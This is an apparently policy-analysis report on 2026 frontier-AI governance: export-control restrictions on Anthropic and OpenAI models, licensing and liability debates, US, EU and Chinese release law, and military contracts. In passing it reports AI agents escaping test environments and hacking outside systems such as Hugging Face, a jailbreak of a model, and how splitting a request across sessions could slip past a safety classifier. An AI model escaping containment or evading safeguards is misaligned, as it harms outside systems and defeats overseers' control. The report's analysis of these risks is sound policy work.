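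OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It accepted the delay as the quickest route to a broad release. CAISI did further testing, OpenAI met officials again, and on 7 July the administration agreed to a general launch, Mitchell reported. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

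| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Export-control letter | Request |
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before public launch |
| Threatened penalty | Criminal and civil penalties | None announced |
| Access while restricted | Nobody until 26 June, then over 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 only | About 20 companies at first |
| Public access | Fable 5 from 1 July | From 9 July |

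OpenAI's early briefings and its preview for trusted partners resembled the review in the executive order. But OpenAI also waited 13 days for permission to launch publicly, which the order does not tell developers to do. Quartz (2026) described the list of approved companies as going beyond the voluntary framework.

### Is this licensing?

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission to sell its product. Critics from left and right argue that the United States now has such a system for frontier models, although Congress never created it and the executive order denies it. The Center for American Progress accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but points to the combined effect of an export ban on one company, a request to its main rival two weeks later, then a "green light" for the rival's launch. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026)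 makes a similar point. After 12 June, people wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, but the limits on GPT-5.6 suggested a policy for the whole industry.

The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had predicted this when Trump signed the order, and it saw the June cases as confirmation. The free-market R Street Institute worries about a "kill-switch" that officials could use whenever somebody reports a flaw, since all software has flaws. The left-leaning Center worries more about political abuse, but it concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against Anthropic's models for legitimate reasons.

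Londoño thinks the arrangement may be worse than explicitly licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. He dislikes that approach too, but a drug regulator must give technical reasons tied to particular risks, and a company can challenge them. In June nobody outside the process knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what later made them safe enough. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and only after the model was on sale.

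The administration's defenders can point out that OpenAI was under no order and could have refused. In Anthropic's case, they say, officials faced an urgent threat, first asked the company to act, and lifted the controls within three weeks. A senior official told Axios that Lutnick was "fixing a problem", according to *AI+ Government* (2026). Christakis (2026), a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, though he allows that it may have been misguided or disproportionate.

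Kessler's testimony makes this defence's claim of voluntary cooperation hard to accept. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler said his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that ignored the executive order's process, and that companies now knew this. A developer that hears this from the official in charge of export controls has good reason to treat a request as an instruction. OpenAI had not heard such a statement in June, but it had seen Anthropic lose its two best models two weeks earlier.

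"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes the pressure on large American developers that sell access to their models, but it suggests a more settled system than existed. A licensing authority normally has an application process, a standard and a duty to decide, and in June officials improvised all three. The government also has much less power over a developer that has already released its weights, because an export order cannot recall the copies. And two cases in one month do not show that every later model needed approval.

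A business that builds a product on Fable cannot plan for a sudden shutdown on a Friday evening. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that buyers who fear losing American technology will switch to alternatives, even inferior ones. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Axios that the order had undermined the government's programme to promote exports of American AI.

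Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks proportionate remedies for security problems in frontier models. In Anthropic's case, officials could have given the company a week to add a stricter filter and left the model on sale in the meantime. That would have carried some risk if the jailbreak was as bad as Sacks believed. But Anthropic eventually dealt with the problem by adding a stricter filter, so the total shutdown may have done little for the public.

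The Commerce Department could also make its rules clearer without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests the department could use 0Y521, a holding category in the export regulations for newly controlled items, to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. All developers could then check their models against the same thresholds before launch. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Even with published thresholds, the department would need a court or Congress to accept that using a model over the internet is an export.

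## What the law says about releasing a dual-use model

Congress has never passed a law on when a developer may release a frontier model, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls instead. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable models, and China makes companies register AI services before offering them to the public.

The table compares these systems. It includes one American bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), because it covers the same questions in unusual detail.

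| | Which models? | What must the developer show before release? | Who can stop a release? | Who can appeal? | What is exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | None by name | Nothing | Commerce Department, through export controls | The developer, but the export act rules out most ordinary court review | Published weights |
| California and New York | Over 10^26 training operations | A public report; large developers also publish a safety framework | Nobody in advance; the states can seek penalties later | The developer, in ordinary courts | Smaller developers, from most duties |
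| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10^26 training operations | Much the same, plus outside audits | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | The developer, at a hearing and then in court | Lawful federal activity |
| European Union | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed over 10^25 operations | Notice to the Commission, tests and risk reduction | European Commission | The developer, in EU courts | Military and national security uses; research and testing before release |
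| China | Generative AI services for the mainland public | A security assessment and registration | Cyberspace Administration of China | The company, in principle, through administrative review | Services not offered to the mainland public |

Only China puts an official between a finished model and its users, and it does so mainly to control what the model tells them.

### The missing federal statute

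The United States came closest to a general rule on frontier models in January 2025, when the Biden administration published its AI diffusion rule. It required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models to most countries. The rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations and exempted weights that a developer had already published. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

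The diffusion rule would not have kept Fable from the public even if it had survived, because it controlled only the transfer of weights.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something closer to licensing later that year. Their bill would make developers above a compute threshold submit models to a Department of Energy testing programme before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would count an open-source release as deployment. But it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", according to the text on Congress.wiki, so a company could still use an untested model internally.

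### State laws, and attempts to override them

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it by the time of release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Developers generally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

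These are disclosure laws, so a company could report a serious risk in its new model and release the model the same day. The states can penalise a developer that misleads the public or breaks its own framework. This gives developers a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to commit to little in them.

The threshold in the state laws is another weakness because it may exclude models that governments most want to examine. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

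Republicans in Congress have repeatedly tried to block state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Republican leaders then tried to add a ban to the annual defence bill but gave up in December, according to PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025). That month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

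In 2026, supporters of overriding state AI laws began offering federal rules in exchange. The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By then, Illinois legislators had also passed a frontier AI safety bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

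The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. This override has no end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois measures as targets. But the bill does not define "new", and the duties California imposes are older than the bill, so a court might have to decide whether they survive.

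One national rulebook would spare developers from following several slightly different ones. But under the bill, states could not act as a backup if the federal regulator turned out to be weak. They could still protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Under the bill, duties grow with the size of the developer. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish a report by the time of release. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and regularly report the risks of internal use to the Commerce Department. For developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, the bill also requires a licensed "independent verification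 organisation" to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards are adequate.

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill does not specify how to weigh benefits such as faster drug research against a small chance of a disastrous cyberattack, so two honest verifiers could disagree about the same model. A verifier cannot block a release, but if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

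The department could raise the compute threshold but never lower it. Yet the bill requires officials to consider more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold because they let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

The most important part for a case like Fable's is section 8, which would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". He could restrict only certain users or uses, including the developer's internal use. Before serving a provisional order, he would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. Once served, the developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. At the hearing, he would have to share the information he relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the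 order.

The provisional order lapses by day 45. To keep the restriction, the Secretary has to replace it with a final order containing written findings. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding. The developer can ask the federal district court in Washington to overturn the order only once it is final, but can bring a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional at any time.

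The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. A hearing under the bill could take until day 40, so the shutdown might have ended before any decision. Anthropic would still have been better off, because the order would have had to describe the danger and state what would end the restriction. Without the bill, the company had to learn this through negotiation.

It is less clear whether the June jailbreak would have justified an order. Anthropic's best argument was that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The bill excludes information that people can already get from "a source other than a foundation model", but Kimi K2.7 is a foundation model, so information from it would not qualify. Anthropic could argue instead that help from an open-weight model is already public, because the bill covers assistance with weapons only if that assistance "is not publicly available". The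 definition of an imminent catastrophic risk would not settle the matter, because it requires only a "present or impending" catastrophic risk and sets no minimum probability.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of catastrophic risk. This would prevent a repeat of June if officials gave catastrophic risk as their reason. But Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence in his letter, and a future Secretary could do the same. The developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

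### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran propose a narrower bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers companies that offer an AI system through a hosted service or similar connection, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used computing power worth more than $100 million to develop it. These companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident", such as when an AI system escapes its operator's control, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

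A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and he would have five days to answer. If he did not answer, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but would have to obey in the meantime or risk penalties of up to $20 million a day.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and to the June order on Fable, in which officials "had to awkwardly use an export law". The bill's text fits neither event well. It excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were in a test when they escaped. The sponsors could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, but the bill does not settle this. The bill's emergency power applies only after an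 incident has occurred, and in Fable's case Amazon reported a jailbreak, not an attack.

LawAI argues that officials in June used powers not designed for frontier AI and gave Anthropic no due process, and it wants legislation as soon as possible. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act would both provide a procedure. The FRONTIER Act would let officials act before any harm occurs, under a rather loose standard. The Kill Switch Act has more concrete triggers, but some of them apply only after people have died.

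Neither bill is close to becoming law. Members of Congress introduced the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to act on AI's dangers before the midterm elections. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

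LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate safety bill in September. Democrats won both houses in November, but a new law must also survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, as Londoño (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. He sees this as a chance for modest rules, but it could just as easily lead to two more years without a statute.

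### Are model weights speech?

Any American law that blocks a release could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. Requiring a licence to publish model weights would be a prior restraint if weights are speech.

The closest parallel is a 1990s case about encryption. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules treated such software as a weapon and required a licence. A federal court agreed with him that the program's source code was speech. An appeals panel also sided with him, but did not extend the protection to object code, the version that computers run. The case never produced a binding precedent.

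Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Weights are billions of numbers, and they resemble object code in that people don't read them to learn what their author thinks. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and people use models to write. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects that writing, so a developer could argue that banning a model burdens its users' speech even if the weights are not speech.

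Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but still wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. This is sensible, because Congress can add the protections now without knowing how the Supreme Court will rule. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that the Court's decisions have left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

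Courts have accepted some licensing of speech if the procedure is fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required that the censor decide quickly and carry the burden of proof, and that a judge rule promptly. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary, but a developer could wait 45 days before a court may review the evidence against its model. If model weights are speech, that delay is probably the weakest part of the bill.

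Agencies also need clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher therefore think a licensing system needs a new statute. They warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, so Congress would have to let the agency move faster without removing the protections that make licensing lawful.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU already has the kind of statute that Congress has not passed. Its AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also add models that were trained with less compute but have similar capabilities. The lower threshold makes the Act more likely to cover efficient models such as those Kaplan described.

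A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer doesn't need approval before the model goes on sale, but it must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary paperwork unless their model has systemic risk.

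The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, and restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The developer can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same model to banks and armies, it must still meet the Act's usual requirements for the civilian version. The Act also exempts research, and that exemption is more troublesome.

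### Agents that left the laboratory

The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked the companies how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers believed that the research exemption put such testing outside the Commission's authority.

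The Act's text supports those lawyers. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Lawmakers wanted to let companies experiment and did not want to regulate every laboratory. An agent that breaks out during an experiment can harm outsiders, but the experiment still does not count as a product launch.

The Commission's better answer to this is that the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks from their "development" as well as from their sale and use. That word would mean little if the duty began only at release. The Commission could also argue that the exclusion does not cover testing in "real world conditions", and that the escapes qualify because they reached other people's servers. This argument is weaker because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory,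 and nobody planned the escapes.

The outcome may depend on which model escaped. Lieu's office blames GPT-5.6 Sol for the Hugging Face attack, and an unreleased OpenAI model was also involved. If Sol was already on sale in Europe at the time, the exemption for testing before release would not cover it. It is less clear whether the exemption covers the unreleased model. If it does, a developer has fewer duties under the Act while a model is still untested, which is when the developer knows least about what the model can do.

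### China's registration and export rules

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under the accompanying standard, the company tests the model with sets of questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should not answer, many of which are political. The regulator can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

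This gives officials more control over release than the American or European laws do, but it is a poor check on cyber skills, because a model can avoid forbidden political topics and still write excellent exploits. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so they do not cover internal use.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore sell foreigners online access to a restricted model but might need a licence to install it in a data centre abroad. This is almost the reverse of Washington's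 June order, which restricted foreigners' use of a hosted model.

The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). How simple the licences are will affect whether the next Kimi model reaches foreign users as easily as K3 did.

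### Gaps that all these systems share

Most of these laws apply when outsiders get access to a model, but a developer may use it internally for months before that. During this time the model can write the company's code, help train its successor or, as happened at OpenAI, attack someone else's network. California requires summaries of these risks, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials restrict internal use in an emergency. No system in the table currently requires a developer to show that a model is safe before its own staff start using it.

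Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so it defeats most remedies, including the EU's power to withdraw a model. American export rules generally do not apply to published software, so a developer can escape a control on its weights by publishing them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints". In practice, a government would have to act before publication or control something that users still need afterwards, such as powerful chips.

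The United States, the EU and China all have emergency powers, but none has a precise standard for using them on a dangerous frontier model. The Commerce Department set no measurable test in June. The EU lets the Commission act on a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, which requires evidence but doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be. China's regulator has wide discretion. A better standard would specify the dangerous ability, the evidence needed and the point at which the restriction ends. The FRONTIER Act comes closest because it would require each order to include the conditions for lifting it.

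### Licensing or liability

One remedy is a licensing statute requiring developers to prove that a model is safe enough before releasing it. Mark and Scher cite aviation, medicines and nuclear power as examples. A drug company, for instance, deals with its regulator at several stages, long before the drug goes on sale. An AI licence could work the same way, with separate approvals for training a model, offering it online and publishing its weights. This could cover a developer's internal use of the model and would stop dangerous weights from being uploaded while that was still possible.

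The best objection to licensing is that officials do not know how to test whether a frontier model is safe. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, for example, did not reach the limit of its abilities. Hiring more staff could shorten a regulator's delays but would not give it a reliable test. Without one, it would either approve models it did not understand or refuse them on instinct. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring licences only for a few measurable abilities, such as writing working exploits, and for major updates that improve them.

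The other remedy is liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm its model causes. Courts could judge what happened instead of predicting it, and a company could be liable for an internal experiment as well as a product. American victims can already sue under general negligence law, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place. In the EU, a new directive extends strict product liability to software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. But the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which would weaken their reason to be careful.

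Liability works badly when the harm is larger than the developer can pay for. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and the company is worth $50 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected cost is $500 million. It may therefore release a model that it would hold back if it had to pay for all the damage. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers have little experience on which to base a price. Victims would also have to prove that a particular model contributed to an attack, which is difficult if the attacker ran downloaded weights on a private machine.

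Liability is the better tool for ordinary harms that a developer can pay to repair. Licensing makes more sense for the few abilities that could cause more damage than any company could pay for, provided officials can measure those abilities. Neither would do much about a developer that publishes dangerous model weights from a country with no such law.

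## Contracts for military and intelligence use

The EU's AI Act exempts military use, and the FRONTIER Act would exempt lawful federal activity. So how an army or intelligence service may use a model depends largely on its contract with the developer and on its own rules.

### How a government buys a model

Federal purchases normally follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets rules on competition, pricing and record-keeping. In 2025 the Department of War used a faster route for frontier models, the "other transaction agreement", which Congress created for research and prototypes. Most of those rules do not apply to these agreements, so the department and the company can negotiate terms such as permitted uses. If the department chose the company competitively and the prototype works, the department can usually move to full production without another competition.

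The department can buy from the developer, from a cloud provider that hosts the model, or from a contractor that builds the model into its own software. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies, began offering them Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's servers in November 2024. An agency that buys Palantir's software may have no contract with Anthropic, in which case Anthropic's rules bind the agency only if its contract with Palantir includes them.

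For secret work, cloud providers run separate data centres, and the government has to approve both the centre and the software. The developer needs staff with security clearances to install updates or investigate a fault. Its models also have to be available on a cloud the government uses. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, the government uses Amazon's cloud, but OpenAI's models were not yet on it when the company announced its classified agreement in February 2026.

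The last part of the deal is the usage policy, the developer's list of things customers must not do with the model. Ordinary customers accept it as written, but a government can ask for exceptions or refuse it.

### From trial projects to "any lawful use"

The US Department of Defense signed agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each was worth up to $200 million, but the department committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at the start. The agreements covered prototypes for combat and office work.

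Civilian agencies got much cheaper deals through the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered a year's use for $1. Google then charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI 42 cents. These prices cannot have covered the cost of running the models. The developers were presumably accepting a loss to win users, since an agency that has built its work around one model will find it harder to switch when the price rises.

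On 9 January 2026 the department issued three memoranda setting out an "AI-first" agenda, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the main memorandum, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, according to the text quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. Defense One (2026) took this to mean that AI would have to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general.

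Hegseth put speed ahead of caution elsewhere in the strategy too. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not quite behave as intended. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that he also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery unless it is set by statute. Many of the department's AI safeguards are internal policies, which the board could waive.

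A developer can still refuse to sign an "any lawful use" contract, as Anthropic did to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department moved to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. The department also planned to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks, according to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

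### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI and the Pentagon had apparently not signed a formal contract when they announced their deal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*. OpenAI then published what it called the relevant language in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The main clause lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says the agreement protects three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

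The published clause on weapons is narrower than the red line. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control over a given weapon, the clause does not apply. The department's policy on autonomous weapons does not require manual control.

The first version of the surveillance clause was similarly weak because it mostly restated existing law. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger wording, under which the system must not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The company and the department agreed that this rules out "deliberate tracking" of people, including with personal data bought from companies. The department also affirmed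 that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could permit some monitoring of Americans. An analyst who searches a foreign group's messages will also read messages from the Americans who wrote to it, and the department could say that this monitoring was not deliberate. But the ban on tracking people with purchased data appears to go further than the law. By agreeing to it, the department accepted a limit on a possibly lawful use less than two months after Hegseth ordered an end to such limits.

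OpenAI says the contract also fixes today's laws and policies, so the department cannot loosen the limits by changing its own rules. The published text only partly supports this. The clause on testing autonomous systems cites the department's directive by its date, 25 January 2023. The clause on human control mentions "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date, and a government lawyer could read that as whatever policy is in force at the time.

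OpenAI relies at least as much on how it delivers the model. The department gets it only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI runs its own safeguards, including classifiers it can update, and its engineers with security clearances work with the department. It says it has not supplied a version without safeguards.

This arrangement is hard to reconcile with a memorandum President Trump signed three months later. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the armed forces depend on. It also bars companies from materially changing such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A classifier that blocks a request prevents a use, and making it stricter might well be a material change. If OpenAI needs approval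 to do that, it no longer has the "full discretion" over its safeguards that it described in February.

The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a developer cannot avoid it by selling through Palantir. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

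OpenAI has published only excerpts of its contract, so outsiders cannot check its claim that the agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's earlier one. The terms for Grok are not public. The NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos must fall under some other arrangement, whose terms are also secret.

### Policies, filters and laws

The developer's written policy, technical safeguards, or the law alone can limit how a government uses a model. The table compares how these limits work on a classified network.

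| Limit | Who sets it | How a breach comes to light | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Developer, in negotiation | The developer learns of it, or someone reports it | Both sides, by changing the contract |
| Technical safeguards | Developer | The system refuses or flags a request | Developer, perhaps only with government approval |
| Law alone | Congress, courts and the department | Government lawyers, inspectors or Congress find it | Congress for statutes, the department for its own policies |

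An analyst might buy phone location records and ask a model to list everyone who attended a protest and where each of them lives. A written policy against domestic surveillance forbids this, but the developer may never find out because it cannot see the network where the work takes place. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract after a violation, but the list would already exist by then, and termination would also cut off everyone who was using the model properly.

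A classifier could stop the request before the model answers. It would be less likely to do so if the analyst first asked the model to match device numbers with overnight locations, then asked about the protest in a separate session. The classifier also may not detect whether the phones belong to Americans, and it will sometimes block legitimate work.

If the law is the only limit, the answer depends on whether the analyst's agency may buy and combine these records. The agency's own lawyers would normally decide that first, probably in secret. Written policies and classifiers can restrict practices that the law permits, but a private company chooses them. The law, by contrast, applies to every supplier and still applies after the contract ends.

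OpenAI says some other developers reduced or removed their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. If so, those developers had few ways to check whether customers kept their promise to follow the policies. OpenAI's combination of safeguards is better in theory, at least as long as the government lets OpenAI control the classifiers.

### Surveillance with purchased data

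The limits American law places on surveillance depend heavily on how the government obtains information. In 2018, the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history from the phone company. Data brokers sell similar records, collected by ordinary phone apps, to anyone who pays. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it bought. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up.

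Other rules still apply to purchased data. Executive Order 12333 and the department's procedures limit when military intelligence may collect and keep information about Americans. OpenAI's contract refers to directives that require a "defined foreign intelligence purpose". The Posse Comitatus Act generally keeps the army out of civilian law enforcement. But a president can change an executive order, and an analysis that leads to no arrest may not count as law enforcement.

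These gaps mattered less when people had to analyze the data. Suppose an agency buys the location records of a million phones, and an analyst needs 30 minutes to write a profile of each owner. The job would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 analysts working for a year. A model that reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500 for each person, at $8 and $40 per million, could do it for $60,000. The legal status of the purchase hasn't changed, but the agency can now profile every owner instead of a few suspects. This is the best reason to think the law is out of date, since lawmakers never had to decide whether to forbid profiling on a scale that nobody could afford.

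NSPM-11 does little to close the gap. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts the memorandum's surveillance ban with the administration's earlier directives, which had no such restriction. But the ban covers only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, so it does not prevent an agency from having a model analyse data it can lawfully buy.

### What the rules on autonomous weapons allow

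The department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An official quoted by Breaking Defense when the revision came out said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

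The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites the Congressional Research Service's explanation that a person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without manual control. A commander could therefore send drones to look for armoured vehicles in a particular valley for two hours and let them choose which ones to hit. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complained that people use "autonomous weapons" and several related terms interchangeably, which can lead to dangerous mistakes in deployment.

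Such a weapon normally goes through two reviews. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the forces can use it, the same officials review it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary can waive the reviews. All of these officials work for the department, and it has told outsiders little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

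OpenAI argues that its models cannot power a fully autonomous weapon because that would require running them on the weapon itself. This is persuasive for a drone that loses its radio link over a battlefield, but less so for the steps before the attack. A model in the cloud could read intelligence reports, identify 200 likely targets and send them to an officer for approval. If the officer had an hour, that would leave 18 seconds to review each target. The officer would approve every strike, but the model would have done most of the choosing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

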